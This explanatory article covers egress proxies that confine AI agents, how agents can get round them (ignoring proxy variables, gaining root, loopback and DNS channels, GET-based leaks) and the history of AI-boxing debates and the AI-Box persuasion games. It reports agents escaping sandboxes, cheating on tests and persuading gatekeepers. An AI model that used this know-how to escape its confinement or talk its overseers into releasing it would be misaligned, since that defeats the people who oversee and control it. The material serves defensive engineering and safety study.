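# Isolating an AI system from the internet with a proxy

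## How a proxy separates an AI system from the internet

An egress proxy is a program that handles the network requests another computer sends out (its "egress" traffic). It checks each request against a set of rules, then forwards, alters, answers or refuses it. Businesses have run such proxies between their office networks and the internet for decades. Developers of AI systems also use them for the computers on which an AI model runs code. These computers have no network connection of their own, so anything they need from outside, such as a software library or a web page, must come through the proxy.

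A proxy can separate an AI system from the internet because a language model cannot reach a network by itself. It takes in text and returns text. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) describes how a second program, the runtime, acts on that text. The runtime sends the model a list of messages. The model returns a structured reply, and the runtime searches it for requests to use a tool, such as a command line or a calendar, and carries them out. The runtime then adds the results to the list and calls the model again, repeating this until the model signals that the task is complete or the loop reaches a limit. An agent is a model that works through tools in this way over many steps. A sandbox is the restricted computer environment in which the agent's commands run, usually a container or a virtual machine.

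Every network request by an agent therefore begins as an ordinary program action, which network equipment can block without inspecting the model. Instructions to the model give much weaker protection. As Pirch and colleagues point out, security guidance in an agent's instructions works only through the model, and text that the model reads later can override it. Tran, Dhesi and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem*, argue that an agent open to manipulation cannot reliably block its own leaks, because it would be enforcing the rules on itself. The control has to sit outside the agent, at a point that all its traffic passes through. They concede that fixed rules can keep an agent away from unapproved destinations but cannot stop it from sending too much information to an approved one.

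### The dangers

Some of the harm an agent can do over a network is accidental. It may mistake a live database for a test copy, or repeat a failing request until it overloads someone else's server.

Prompt injection means planting instructions in material that the model will read. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* gives the example of a bug report containing a command that would send a developer's latest code change to a stranger's server. Injection often leads to data theft, but data can also leak without an attacker. GitHub attributes possible leaks by its Copilot agent to "surprising behavior" as well as to malicious instructions.

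Cheating matters mostly in tests and training. An agent that can search the web may look up the answer instead of working it out, so its score doesn't measure its ability to solve the problem. An agent may also deliberately try to escape its sandbox. This is the worry behind "AI boxing", the older idea of confining an AI system and allowing it only narrow contact with the outside world. Escape became a practical concern in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents reached the internet through a service meant to mediate their access.

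### Three ways to connect a sandbox

A sandbox with a direct connection can reach any address on the internet, so safety depends on the model's conduct and on whatever defences the other end has. Cutting the connection entirely prevents harm through the network, but it also limits the agent considerably. Anthropic warns users of the cloud version of Claude Code, its programming agent, that software installation fails when they set network access to "None". If the agent's runtime is inside the sandbox, full disconnection also cuts it off from the model. In *How to force AI agents to use an egress proxy*, the engineer simedw describes calls to the model provider as the most basic reason an agent needs a network, unless the model runs locally.

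Mediated access lies between full internet access and none. The sandbox's only way out leads to a mediator, which is either a proxy or a more specialised service, such as an internal store of software packages or a stored copy of the web. The mediator's operator draws up an allowlist of the destinations or requests that may pass.

Commercial products offer all three arrangements as settings, under different names. Examples are the cloud version of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, and the agent sandboxes from Docker, which makes software for running programs in containers.

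| Product | Open access | Allowlist | No access | Starting point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex cloud (OpenAI) | All (unrestricted) | On, with chosen domains | Off | Off |
| Claude Code cloud (Anthropic) | Full | Limited | None | Limited, with package registries |
| Docker sandboxes (Docker) | Open | Balanced | Locked Down | The user chooses |

The labels for these settings don't describe the systems exactly. According to OpenAI's *Cloud environments*, all outbound traffic from Codex passes through a proxy "for security and abuse prevention purposes", and Anthropic does the same for the sandboxes it hosts. Even their most open setting is therefore mediated access, with very permissive rules. The closed settings also have exceptions. Codex runs a setup script with full internet access before the agent starts. In Claude Code, traffic to the code-hosting site GitHub bypasses the allowlist in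 every setting, as does traffic to outside services that the user has linked to the session. A statement that an agent had "no internet access" may therefore apply only to certain phases or certain traffic.

### Installing a Python package through a proxy

Suppose an agent needs pandas, a Python library for working with tables of data. The steps below follow the company V7's production system, as simedw describes it. Other designs differ in the order of the checks and in how much the proxy can read.

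The model's reply contains the command `pip install pandas`. The runtime passes the command to the command line in the sandbox, which starts pip, Python's usual installer. pip reads the proxy's address from environment variables, which are named values that programs read when they start. A program can ignore these variables, so firewall rules enforce the use of the proxy by dropping every packet not sent to its address and port.

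pip now has to reach pypi.org, the site of the public registry for Python software. Networks deliver data to numerical addresses, so a computer would normally begin with a query to DNS, the system that translates names such as pypi.org into those addresses. In simedw's design the sandbox has no DNS. pip hands the name to the proxy, and the proxy does the translation. Part of the reason is that DNS queries can serve as a covert channel, a way of passing information through something not meant to carry it. The other part is control over destinations: if the sandbox did its own lookups, a request could carry a permitted name and still go to a forbidden address.

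The request to the proxy includes a short-lived token that identifies this run of the agent and the customer it belongs to. The proxy verifies the token and checks whether pypi.org is on the list of domains this run may use. Most such lists would include it; OpenAI has it in a preset of about 70 domains that programmers commonly need. If pypi.org is not on the list, the proxy refuses the request. This rule, called default deny, blocks everything the operator has not expressly permitted. Docker's *Policies* applies it to all outbound web traffic.

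Saltzer and Schroeder argued for default deny in their 1975 tutorial, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. A mistake in a list of permissions tends to block something legitimate, so somebody soon complains, but when a mistake in a list of prohibitions lets something through, it may go unnoticed in normal use.

Once the name has passed, the proxy looks up its address and rejects the request if the address belongs to a private or internal network. pip's connection uses TLS, the protocol behind web addresses that begin with "https", which hides the contents of the traffic from everything between the two ends. A proxy can pass the encrypted stream along without decrypting it, but then its rules can apply only to the destination. In October 2025, Anthropic described the network filter in Claude Code's local sandbox as restricting domains without otherwise inspecting the traffic.

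simedw's proxy uses TLS interception instead. It ends pip's encrypted connection itself, with a certificate that programs in the sandbox accept because the operator has installed the proxy's own certificate authority there. It then opens a second encrypted connection to the real site, and in between it can read and change the request. The difference matters even for a package. A rule about the domain alone treats a download and an upload to the same site alike, whereas a proxy that sees the request can allow only the methods that fetch data.

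The proxy connects to the address it has checked and retrieves the registry's list of pandas files. The files are on another host, files.pythonhosted.org, so pip sends another request and the proxy repeats the procedure. It does so again for each library that pandas depends on. If the operator had permitted only pypi.org, the installation would fail when pip requested the files.

Many organisations shorten this path with a package mirror, an internal server that stores or fetches packages so that pip in a sandbox connects only to the mirror and not to public registries. But a mirror that fetches packages on demand needs a route to the internet. It then mediates between the sandbox and the internet, so its rules matter as much as the proxy's.

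When the files arrive, pip unpacks them, and the runtime adds pip's final message to the model's next input. If the proxy refuses the request, the model receives an error message the same way and may well try another method. Some products also notify a person. GitHub's *Configure internet access for Copilot coding agent* (2025) says a warning will appear on the pull request, the page where a developer reviews the agent's proposed changes. Claude Code's local sandbox immediately notifies the user, who can deny the request, allow it once or allow it permanently.

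Finally, the proxy logs the request. simedw counts being able to trace what happened among the design's main practical benefits, since all traffic passes through one point and the token ties each request to a run. But the entry for pandas would show only that the run fetched certain files from a permitted host. The proxy checks where the code came from but not what it does. If the package is malicious, it runs in the sandbox with whatever access the agent has, and the proxy can only limit where it sends data afterwards.

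### The reference monitor

Computer security had a standard for this kind of checkpoint long before AI agents existed. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) was a report to the US Air Force on computers that people with different security clearances had to share. The usual defence was to keep outsiders away from the machine, but Anderson's panel assumed a malicious user who had a legitimate account and could write and run any program. An agent with a command line is in much the same position, whether or not anyone suspects it of malice.

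The panel's answer was the reference monitor, which checks each reference a program makes to data, a device or another program against a list of what the program's user may do. The list is like a table in which the rows are users and programs, the columns are the things they might use, and the cells hold the permitted actions. For a sandbox, the rows would be runs of an agent and the columns would be hosts on the internet.

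Anderson set three requirements for the mechanism that does the checking. It must resist tampering. Every access must invoke it, without exception. And it must be small enough for people to analyse and test it completely, because otherwise nobody can know that the other two hold. Attacking the system to see whether it breaks is no substitute, in the panel's view: if a team of testers fails to get in, the security of the system is merely unknown. (No such team known to the panel had yet failed.)

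The report then applied the requirements to Honeywell's GCOS III, a commercial operating system of the time. The hardware confined each user's program to its own region of memory, but this check did not apply when the operating system acted on the program's behalf, so not every access invoked it. If the operating system itself is counted as the checking mechanism, then the mechanism contained between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify, and testers had broken into it repeatedly.

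Saltzer and Schroeder called the second requirement complete mediation, a term engineers still use. For them, "every access" includes access during start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance as well as normal operation. Complete mediation requires a reliable way to identify the source of each request, which the token provides in simedw's design. They also advised suspicion of any system that remembers earlier decisions to save time, since permissions change. In Claude Code's cloud sandboxes, for example, a change to the network setting takes up to about a minute to reach running sessions.

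Start-up is harder to secure. In Codex, OpenAI sensibly removes passwords and other secrets before the agent begins, but the setup script runs earlier, with both those secrets and full internet access. No allowlist restricts a hostile package that arrives during setup. Under Anderson's rule, any program that the monitor does not check becomes part of the security apparatus, and must be tamper-proof and small enough to verify. A package mirror with its own route to the internet therefore has to meet the same standard as the proxy.

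How well a proxy resists tampering depends mainly on where it runs. Claude Code's local sandbox, introduced in Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025), uses a proxy that runs outside the sandbox, and the agent's programs reach the proxy through a single local connection. Anthropic adds that network control also requires control over files, because an agent that can alter files elsewhere on the machine could escape the sandbox and gain network access.

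Keeping the mechanism small is the hardest requirement for modern proxies to meet. A program that only compares a host name with a list can be short, but simedw's proxy also decrypts traffic, swaps placeholder passwords for real ones, rewrites requests meant for one model provider so that another can answer them, and meters usage for billing. Several of these functions give the operator finer control over the agent, but all of them add code to the one component that must be free of mistakes.

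## The AI boxing debate on the Extropians and SL4 mailing lists

Anderson's panel designed the reference monitor with a hostile human programmer in mind, whereas the AI boxing debate concerned an adversary more intelligent than the people who built the box. Many participants thought the strength of the technical barrier would hardly matter, because the machine would persuade someone to open the box.

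### Drexler and Vinge on confinement

Two writers set out the main positions before the mailing lists took them up. Eric Drexler's *Engines of Creation* (1986) popularised nanotechnology, the idea of building things with machines the size of molecules. Because some of these machines might copy themselves, Drexler proposed experimenting with them in sealed laboratories. These would let out information but not the machines, and any attempt to open one would destroy its contents. Drexler was similarly hopeful about machine intelligence. According to Vinge's *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he thought rules or physical confinement would let people safely examine and use the results of superhuman devices.

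Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction novelist, thought confinement "intrinsically impractical". He asked readers to imagine being shut in a house with only limited data access to their masters outside, who think a million times more slowly. One minute for the masters would be nearly two years for the prisoner. Vinge argued that a prisoner with years to think could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would happen to set them free.

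Drexler's laboratory blocks objects but lets information through, and Vinge's prisoner uses information to escape. The escape requires both speed and masters who act on the prisoner's advice without foreseeing its effects. A prisoner who could give only answers that are easy to check, such as the factors of a large number, would have far fewer means of escape. Limited data access also hampers the prisoner, since thinking for a long time about a world one can't observe may not produce a reliable plan.

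Vinge called a mind that is merely fast "weakly superhuman" and expected a strongly superhuman one to differ in kind. He suggested that a dog's mind running at very high speed might gain no human insight in a thousand years.

He also made an economic argument against building rules into the machine's mind. Rules strict enough to be safe would make the machine less capable than an unrestricted one, so competition would favour the more dangerous model. The same argument applies to a box, which also makes the machine less capable.

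### The two lists

The Extropians list, which began in the early 1990s, was a discussion forum for people who hoped to overcome ageing, scarcity and the limits of human intelligence through technology. Eliezer Yudkowsky set up SL4, a more specialised list, for the most extreme of these subjects. SL4 stands for "shock level four", the top of a scale he had devised for how startling a view of the future is. Yudkowsky was a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small organisation that wanted to build "Friendly" AI, meaning AI that would reliably act for people's good.

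SL4 was active by April 2001, when Arctic Fox (2001) referred Extropians readers to its archive for discussion of "seed AI", an AI that could improve its own program. The list declined later in the decade as much of the conversation moved to blogs, including LessWrong, which Yudkowsky founded in 2009. SL4 and Extropians shared members and arguments. Those who wrote about boxing included Hal Finney, a programmer and cryptographer, and Anders Sandberg, who later co-wrote an academic paper on the subject.

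### Forms of confinement on the lists

In October 2000, James Rogers argued on the Extropians list that people could deploy an AI under control. If they weren't yet able to deal with an emergency, they could put hard limits on the AI's resources until they were. He said the AI would be extraordinarily useful even below its potential, and the money it earned could begin to pay for moving people off the planet before anyone removed the limits.

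Dan Fabulich (2000), in *Let's hear Eugene's ideas*, replied that the AI could convince people to let it out, especially if its arguments reached a wide public. He doubted that a liberal democracy could keep a machine locked up while it begged for a little access. It might ask only for "monitored access" or a web browser, which could seem harmless. He accepted that cutting off all communication would work in principle, but said the owners would then have "a giant space heater" and might as well switch it off.

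Fabulich's monitored browser resembles mediated access, but he did not say who would monitor it or what they would block. He gave it as an example of the small concessions a confined AI would use to get free.

Carl Feynman made a fuller version of this argument on SL4 in June 2001. Another member, Jimmy Wales, had imagined visiting a boxed superintelligence for half an hour, armed and without a key. Feynman agreed that a box is easy to keep shut if nobody ever means to open it, but said the difficulty is deciding when to open it. He described a series of visitors who come out with excellent stock tips, advice that saves a marriage, a proof of a famous mathematical conjecture, spiritual insights and a pill for schizophrenia. The machine never asks for release, but the visitors do, each for a good reason, and soon the board of directors, a crowd on the lawn or the government joins in. Feynman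 thought a superintelligence might well be able to control minds, but he left this out because some readers disputed it, and relied only on ordinary demand for the machine's services.

By July 2002 people were discussing several kinds of box. The basic version was sealed hardware that could communicate with the programmers only through a text-only terminal. Yudkowsky expected people to suggest next sealing a whole laboratory, or training the AI with exposure to the outside world and boxing it afterwards. Many people proposed keeping the AI in the box until it had convinced its makers that it was Friendly. This gives the AI a reason to convince them even if it is not Friendly.

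Yudkowsky also mentioned read-only internet access in the rules for his AI-Box experiment. He gave "input-only access" to a connection that can send arbitrary GET requests as an example of something a real AI could obviously use to get loose. A GET request, which a browser sends to fetch a page, looks like reading to its user, but whoever makes the request also composes the address, and the server receives that text and may act on it. A proxy rule that permits only GET requests, like the one that allows pip to download and not upload, therefore restricts the form of the traffic without making it one-way.

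None of the posters in these messages proposed a proxy that checks each request against rules, or a stored copy of the web like the one OpenAI adopted for training in 2026. Someone may have suggested either elsewhere in the large archives. The posters here seem to have regarded any network connection as almost the same as releasing the AI, so they would have had little reason to work out rules for the traffic.

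### The AI-Box experiment

*AI-Box Experiments* (Yudkowsky, 2002), dated 6 July 2002, opens with an argument that Yudkowsky expected the Extropians list to recognise. Somebody proposes sealing the AI in hardware with one communications channel. Yudkowsky answers that a "transhuman" AI, one well beyond human intelligence, would make its keepers want to release it. The other person can't imagine anything the AI could say to cause this, since a person can always say no. Yudkowsky responded by offering to play the AI himself. He reported that he had done so twice, and linked to a protocol for anyone who wanted to repeat the experiment.

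Two people talk in a private text chat for at least two hours. One plays the AI and the other plays the gatekeeper, who decides whether to release it. If the gatekeeper still refuses at the end, the AI player pays a small sum agreed beforehand.

The protocol identifies two "very strong" claims in dispute. One is that a transhuman mind can take over a human mind through a text-only terminal. The other is the gatekeeper's claim that, having made up his mind, he can't imagine how even a real transhuman AI could persuade him. In a reply to Michael Wiik, who had called the experiment ridiculous, Yudkowsky said that its purpose was to show people who made the second claim that they were wrong. The reasoning is that if a human can persuade a resolute gatekeeper, a more intelligent machine certainly could. But if the human playing the AI fails, that is only weak evidence about what a transhuman AI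 could do, so a single win for the gatekeeper does little to support boxing.

The rules let the AI player lie and ignore the usual ethics of persuasive argument. In character, he can promise the gatekeeper anything, but he can't offer real money or favours, arrange for someone else to offer them, or threaten the gatekeeper in real life. The release counts only if it is voluntary. Tricking the gatekeeper into typing the words doesn't count, nor does getting him to accept something a real AI could use to escape, such as the GET connection or a blueprint for a dangerous device.

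The gatekeeper has to keep talking for the agreed time and can't turn away from the screen or threaten to destroy the machine if it argues for its freedom. He may otherwise resist however he likes, including by being illogical, dropping out of character or refusing to be convinced. He can't get out of the conversation by making impossible demands. If he insists on a cure for cancer, the AI player can produce one by saying so, and if he wants a week to think, the game skips ahead a week. He alone has the power and the right to release the AI, and he can't consult friends or refer the matter to a committee.

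The AI player also decides the results of any test within the game. If the gatekeeper inspects the AI's source code, the AI player tells him what he finds. The gatekeeper can't declare that the AI's cancer cure has killed the patients. Yudkowsky justified this by arguing that a sufficiently advanced AI could rewrite its own code and manipulate how its thoughts appear.

Wiik had objected that the AI player might cheat from the start, when agreeing to the protocol. Yudkowsky answered that the gatekeeper makes the final decision about what breaks the rules and has to send the public message admitting that he released the AI. He added that if the AI player can get the gatekeeper to consent to a violation, "that shows something in itself".

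These rules came after the first two games, which had only a secrecy condition and the two-hour minimum. Yudkowsky says he still followed the AI player's rules in both, and that he wished he had thought of the gatekeeper's rules earlier. The second game lasted about four hours. Yudkowsky told Finney that the gatekeeper must listen for at least two hours, but the AI may continue for as long as it can hold his attention.

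Yudkowsky's policy in 2002 was to play only against people who advocated boxing a transhuman AI and said they couldn't imagine how one would persuade them. He later relaxed it. Yudkowsky (2008) recalls in *Shut up and do the impossible!* that people began to offer him thousands of dollars if he could talk them into releasing him. They seemed more curious than convinced that boxing would work, but the money tempted him. After checking that they could afford to lose it, he played three more games.

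| When | Gatekeeper | Money at stake | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2002 | Nathan Russell | $10 from Yudkowsky if he failed | Released the AI |
| July 2002 | David McFadzean | $20 from Yudkowsky if he failed | Released the AI |
| Between 2002 and 2008 | Carl Shulman | A much larger sum | Released the AI |
| Between 2002 and 2008 | Russell Wallace | A much larger sum | Kept it in |
| Between 2002 and 2008 | D. Alex | A much larger sum | Kept it in |

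After the two defeats Yudkowsky stopped. He disliked the person he became when he started to lose.

Yudkowsky has never published what he said in any of the games. When a poster called Zero Powers asked to see the conversations, he refused because he thought readers would decide that they wouldn't have fallen for it. He thought they would find it harder to convince themselves they were immune if they didn't know what had happened. He added, as a joke, that he didn't want anyone else to know "the human root password", a root password being one that gives complete control of a machine. In 2008 he gave a single hint, that he had used no clever special trick and had done it "the hard way".

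### Replies on the Extropians list

Hal Finney (2002) accepted the results and admired them, saying he would never have believed that people who seemed firmly committed could change their minds so quickly. But he questioned whether the gatekeepers had been as committed as they said. He wondered what consequences they imagined would follow if they gave in, and why they wanted to keep the AI in the box at all. He suggested that third parties question the gatekeeper in public before the game and offer reasons to hold out, so that readers could judge the gatekeeper's resolve. Yudkowsky liked the idea and added it to the protocol page as a recommendation.

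Sandberg (2002) proposed playing the scenario as a role-playing game, with a committee of gatekeepers, a setting that gave people stronger motives to keep the AI confined, and perhaps an audience. He worried that his own gaming group might make it too easy, because in their last session they had accepted a proposal from a posthuman with a bad reputation. Yudkowsky was interested but asked him to report any such session as role-play, because a good role-playing game gives each side a fair chance, whereas finding that the AI had no chance would have been a valid result of the experiment.

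The protocol page lists committees among the variants worth trying. In one, the gatekeepers are authorised to release the AI only if they act together, though each could physically do it alone, and the AI can talk to any of them in secret. This is much closer to how an organisation would guard something dangerous. Yudkowsky said he had no time to run this variant.

Colin Hales (2002) rejected the premise because he couldn't see how the AI had got into the box. He argued that an AI could only understand its jailer well enough to argue its way out if it had learned about people, which it couldn't have done if it was raised in isolation. Yudkowsky mostly agreed, but thought the point irrelevant if he could show that people are unable to keep the AI in. In a second message, Hales argued that isolation would also harm the AI's character. He compared it to prison, which surrounds offenders with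 more examples of bad behaviour, and said that starting life in sensory confinement would teach the AI deprivation, "a recipe to construct an AI worth fearing". He preferred to have the AI out of the box from the first day, learning kindness from contact with people, though he admitted that everyone would die if this failed.

The first half of Hales's argument holds for language models. Developers train them on enormous quantities of human writing before putting them in any sandbox, so the models already contain a great deal of information about how people think and what persuades them. Yudkowsky had mentioned this sequence in passing, with exposure to the world first and the box afterwards. A box may still be useful, but an operator can't assume that the system inside lacks information about people.

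### How much the games show

Yudkowsky calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". Even if the five gatekeepers had been a random sample, three releases in five games would give a standard 95% confidence interval of about 15% to 95% for the release rate. But the gatekeepers were volunteers from a small community that took superintelligence seriously.

Five games can still count against the extreme claim that gatekeepers of this kind almost never give in. If they gave in only once in a hundred games, the chance of three or more releases in five would be roughly one in 100,000. Provided that the results are honest, the games are therefore decent evidence that some intelligent people who expect to hold out will not. The protocol calls for both players to announce the match beforehand and for the gatekeeper to send the message announcing any release, which makes it harder to hide defeats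 or invent victories.

The later games suggest that motivation matters a great deal. Shulman, the one gatekeeper who released the AI in a high-stakes game, later wrote that he had intended to be indifferent to the money because he wanted to see Yudkowsky's methods. He didn't think Yudkowsky could win against anyone with a real outside motive to win. That fits the pattern, although three games are weak evidence.

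Others on LessWrong replied that a bet can also distort the game. A gatekeeper with thousands of dollars at stake has a reason to refuse even if he concludes that releasing the AI would be right within the story. A real gatekeeper would face strong incentives in both directions, as Feynman's visitors had already shown without a game, since the machine might cure diseases or make its owners rich.

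*What The Lord of the Rings Teaches Us About AI Alignment* gives another reason to doubt the results of the games: guards seldom release prisoners voluntarily, even prisoners more intelligent than they are. If Yudkowsky were in prison, it argues, he probably couldn't talk a guard into freeing him within a few hours. But a prison guard has no right to release anyone, and he works among colleagues, locked doors and records. The protocol removes these safeguards and gives one person sole authority. So the comparison doesn't necessarily discredit the games, and may instead show that institutions can protect a secret or a prisoner where an individual's determination would fail.

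The rule about test results also favours the AI more than it may appear to. The AI player in these games was an ordinary human who had to persuade with human abilities, but the rules gave him the power to defeat every inspection. A real laboratory could try out the cancer cure or monitor the machine's activity, and a chat between two people cannot show whether a particular AI could falsify all of that evidence.

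The experiment's secrecy is its hardest feature to assess. Yudkowsky reasonably feared that readers of a transcript would prepare a reply to one argument and wrongly conclude that they could resist others. But without transcripts, nobody can tell whether he won with arguments that a real AI could use. Some readers suspected that he had persuaded the gatekeepers by arguing that letting him out would make people take the danger of AI more seriously. That argument would work on players who shared his concerns, but it would depend on the AI not being real. Yudkowsky denied bribing the gatekeepers or otherwise violating the spirit of the experiment, but they could not contradict him without his consent.

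In ordinary security research, engineers learn from attacks because someone describes the weakness well enough for others to repair it. But the AI-Box games showed, at most, that a weakness exists, and gave defenders almost nothing specific to repair.

Other people have played since, often under the same rules. *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)* reports two victories for the AI player, who received so many requests for further games that he raised his price to $300, plus $450 if he won. The players in *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* also kept the secrecy rule. One reader of that account offered to bet at least $10,000 against $1,000 that nobody could make him release the AI. After more than a decade of games and reports, sceptics still had no way to settle the matter without playing.

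### The gatekeeper and the allowlist

A proxy refuses any host that isn't on its allowlist, whatever reasons the agent gives, and none of the five games is relevant to that. If the agent can't change the rules and never communicates with anyone who can, it has no gatekeeper to persuade.

That condition is hard to keep because people write and change the rules. A user who approves new connections in Claude Code's local sandbox is a gatekeeper, though for one destination at a time. The user may know little about the request beyond the agent's explanation, and few users will spend two hours considering the request.

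The rules also tend to loosen over time. Wrongly blocked requests draw complaints, as Saltzer and Schroeder observed, and the usual remedy is to add an entry to the list of what is allowed. Nobody complains about an entry that is no longer necessary, so it stays. The list can grow this way for years through sensible decisions, without any manipulation by the AI. This resembles Fabulich's plea for just a web browser, on a smaller scale.

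Organisations can use defences that the AI-Box protocol deliberately excludes, such as requiring two people to approve a change, giving the decision to someone who doesn't read the agent's output, or imposing a delay that nobody can skip. These measures make persuasion harder, but they also make the system slower and more annoying to use, so the people who depend on the agent will press for exceptions. Shulman, who had lost as a gatekeeper, still supported boxes of some kind because he thought they were cheap, might help with a wide range of systems, and would work better when the AI was only modestly superhuman.

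Researchers can now study AI persuasion using actual AI systems instead of people pretending to be them. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., June 2026) found that AI systems out-persuaded champion debaters and were nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations of real money. The donations are particularly relevant because people gave up money, which they might not have to do to change an opinion.

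Deciding whether to give to charity is very different from a gatekeeper's decision. People who hear a charity appeal usually haven't resolved in advance to refuse, and giving is respectable. A security engineer asked to open a route to the internet has instructions, colleagues and reasons for suspicion. Even so, the list members who said they could always just say no were comparing themselves with an opponent they had to imagine. Some AI systems now outperform expert humans at some kinds of persuasion, which makes it less sensible to rely on one employee's firmness.

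An AI could also escape without persuading anyone. OpenAI's agents reached the internet in July 2026 by going through a mediating service. List members had considered technical escapes, but Fabulich passed over them as "cybernetic McGuyver scenarios", after the television hero who improvises gadgets, and Yudkowsky deliberately excluded them from his game. The discussions concentrated on the gatekeeper and left such services largely unexamined.

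### Academic proposals, 2010 to 2017

From 2010 a few academics tried to define AI boxing more precisely. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers suggested developing advanced AI inside a simulated world. In the strictest version, which he called leakproof, no information would pass in either direction, over a network or otherwise. Nobody could learn anything from such a system, so it would be as pointless as Fabulich's space heater, and observing it would leak information. Chalmers therefore also considered what information gets in, since a system that knows nothing about human beings would find it harder to manipulate them. Hales thought this ignorance would prevent an AI from ever arguing with its jailer, but a model trained on the web doesn't have it.

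Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, in *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012), studied an "Oracle AI", which has no network connection and acts on the world only by answering questions. They examined ways to strengthen this arrangement, including physical isolation and resetting the oracle after it answers, so that it can't pursue a plan from one conversation to the next. They concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous. People may act on its advice, as Vinge had said of his prisoner.

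In *Leakproofing the Singularity* (2012), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy formally defined the problem as preventing an AI from exchanging information with its surroundings, through official or hidden channels, without authorisation from the people in charge of its confinement. He built on Butler Lampson's 1973 confinement problem, which concerned ordinary programs that leak their users' data.

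Yampolskiy also wanted to narrow the official channel. The operators might ask only questions that people could eventually answer for themselves, and accept answers only from a fixed set of choices. A choice among eight options carries at most three bits of information, too little for the AI to argue for its release, whereas the two-hour chat in the AI-Box game has room for thousands of words. The method slows the AI's influence on people but doesn't eliminate it, because answers add up over many questions and somebody has to choose the options. It also rules out most of the work people would want a programming agent to do.

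*The AGI Containment Problem* (2016), by James Babcock, János Kramár and Roman Yampolskiy, approaches containment as a problem of testing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system with roughly human breadth of ability or more. Developers will want to test such a system before using it, but the test itself may be dangerous. The system could have reasons to tamper with the test environment, copy itself onto the internet or convince its operators to do something harmful. The paper surveys the requirements for a container that would make tests safe and reliable, and the mechanisms available for building one. In this account, the network and the operators are both escape routes that the container has to control.

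*Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (2017) covered sandboxing software for intelligent programs at every level of ability. The sandbox was meant to guard against information leaks, attacks on other computers from inside, and social engineering, which means manipulating people into granting access. The human gatekeeper was now one part of a system that also needed sound software. This is closer to current practice than anything on the mailing lists. But unlike a system under test, which can usually do without outside access until the test is over, a programming agent may need a new library in the middle of a task. Its operators have to provide a route out so that it doesn't need to find another.

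## Closing every route except the proxy

A proxy confines an agent only if the agent has no other way to reach the network. The environment variables that direct pip and other programs to the proxy are inside the sandbox, so an agent with a command line can change or delete them. Some programs also ignore these variables. If the sandbox has an ordinary route to the internet, the agent or a program it runs can bypass the proxy by connecting directly.

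Proxy settings help ordinary programs find the permitted route to the internet, but something outside the agent's control has to block every other route. As *Arctic-SWE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) puts it, "Proxy configuration is connectivity, not containment." The paper's system trains coding agents by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks many times and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. If an unguarded connection leads to the answers, an agent that comes across it a few times will learn to use it more often, even if it never set out to escape.

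### Four ways to enforce the route

The easiest barrier to reason about is a sandbox whose only network link leads to the proxy. On Linux, the operator can build one by running the programs in a network namespace, which has its own network interfaces and routing table. Programs in a new namespace can't reach anything outside it until the operator adds a link, so the operator adds only the one to the proxy. If a program ignores its proxy settings, its packets still can't reach anything else.

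A virtual machine can have the same single link and is better isolated from the host, because it runs its own operating-system kernel instead of sharing the host's. Docker's *Network policies* describes agent sandboxes of this type, in which the proxy runs on the user's computer, outside the virtual machine. Web requests have to go through the proxy, and Docker blocks other kinds of connection. Closing the other routes only ensures that the proxy's rules apply, and in the experimental version described, from early 2026, the default rules permitted the whole public internet.

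Firewall rules instead leave a general network link in place but stop the agent from using it. *Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) used such rules to test coding agents under the kind of restrictions that companies impose. The proxy runs in the same sandbox as the agent, but as root, the administrator account, while the agent has an ordinary account. The firewall rule applies to the agent's account, and therefore to every program the agent starts, but not to root, so the proxy can still connect to the outside.

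This makes the network barrier depend on the barrier between accounts, since an agent that became root could stop the proxy or delete the rule. Davidovich and colleagues therefore locked the root password and set a kernel option that prevents the agent's programs from gaining privileges. They also blocked the ports through which the sandbox provider controls the machine, because an agent that reached them might get around the other restrictions.

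Liu and colleagues enforce their rule further from the agent, in the network of the cluster (the group of machines that hosts the sandboxes). The rule blocks all outbound traffic except to the training system and a proxy for software packages. Gaining root access inside a sandbox would not by itself let an agent change the rule, because it is enforced outside the sandbox.

*AgentBouncer* (Joos and Pradel, 2026) checks each connection when a program requests it. To open a network connection, a program has to ask the kernel, using a system call named "connect". AgentBouncer has the kernel pass these calls to a supervising process before carrying them out. The supervisor permits connections to the proxy and to the loopback address, which a computer uses to reach itself, and denies all others.

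Killing a process after it misbehaves can be too late to stop an attack. Joos and Pradel compared AgentBouncer with AgentSentinel, an earlier defence that monitors what programs do and kills offending processes. In 24 of their 340 test attacks, AgentSentinel killed the process only after the attack had taken full effect.

A connect call reveals only a numerical address and a port, so installing a package and stealing data can look identical. AgentBouncer therefore uses its system-call check to force traffic through the proxy, which decrypts web requests and has a language model judge those that no existing rule or earlier decision covers. AgentSentinel, which doesn't inspect the contents of requests, judged the connection to the attacker safe in 32 of 100 network attacks, compared with 2 for AgentBouncer.

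Joos and Pradel permit loopback connections because these never leave the development environment, but another program on the same machine could receive the data and forward it. The exception is safe only if no local service can reach the internet without going through the proxy, which is easier to guarantee in a container built for one task than on a developer's laptop.

The fourth method rebuilds traffic instead of filtering it. A network stack is the software that turns a program's data into packets and keeps track of its connections. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a system that sends each sandbox's packets to a separate component with its own network stack. If the rules allow a connection, this component makes a new one on the program's behalf. Otherwise, it drops or rejects the attempt. Permitted connections then pass through tunnels, labelled with the sandbox's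 identity, to an egress service shared by the whole cluster.

Reflection, which used these sandboxes to train its Beam model, keeps network control separate from the software that isolates the agent's programs. It first ran every sandbox on gVisor, which handles programs' system calls itself instead of passing them directly to the host's kernel. Some tasks ran incorrectly because gVisor didn't reproduce Linux exactly, so Reflection moved them to small virtual machines. The network component uses gVisor's networking code but works with either kind of sandbox, so Reflection can replace the isolation software or the network component without rebuilding the other.

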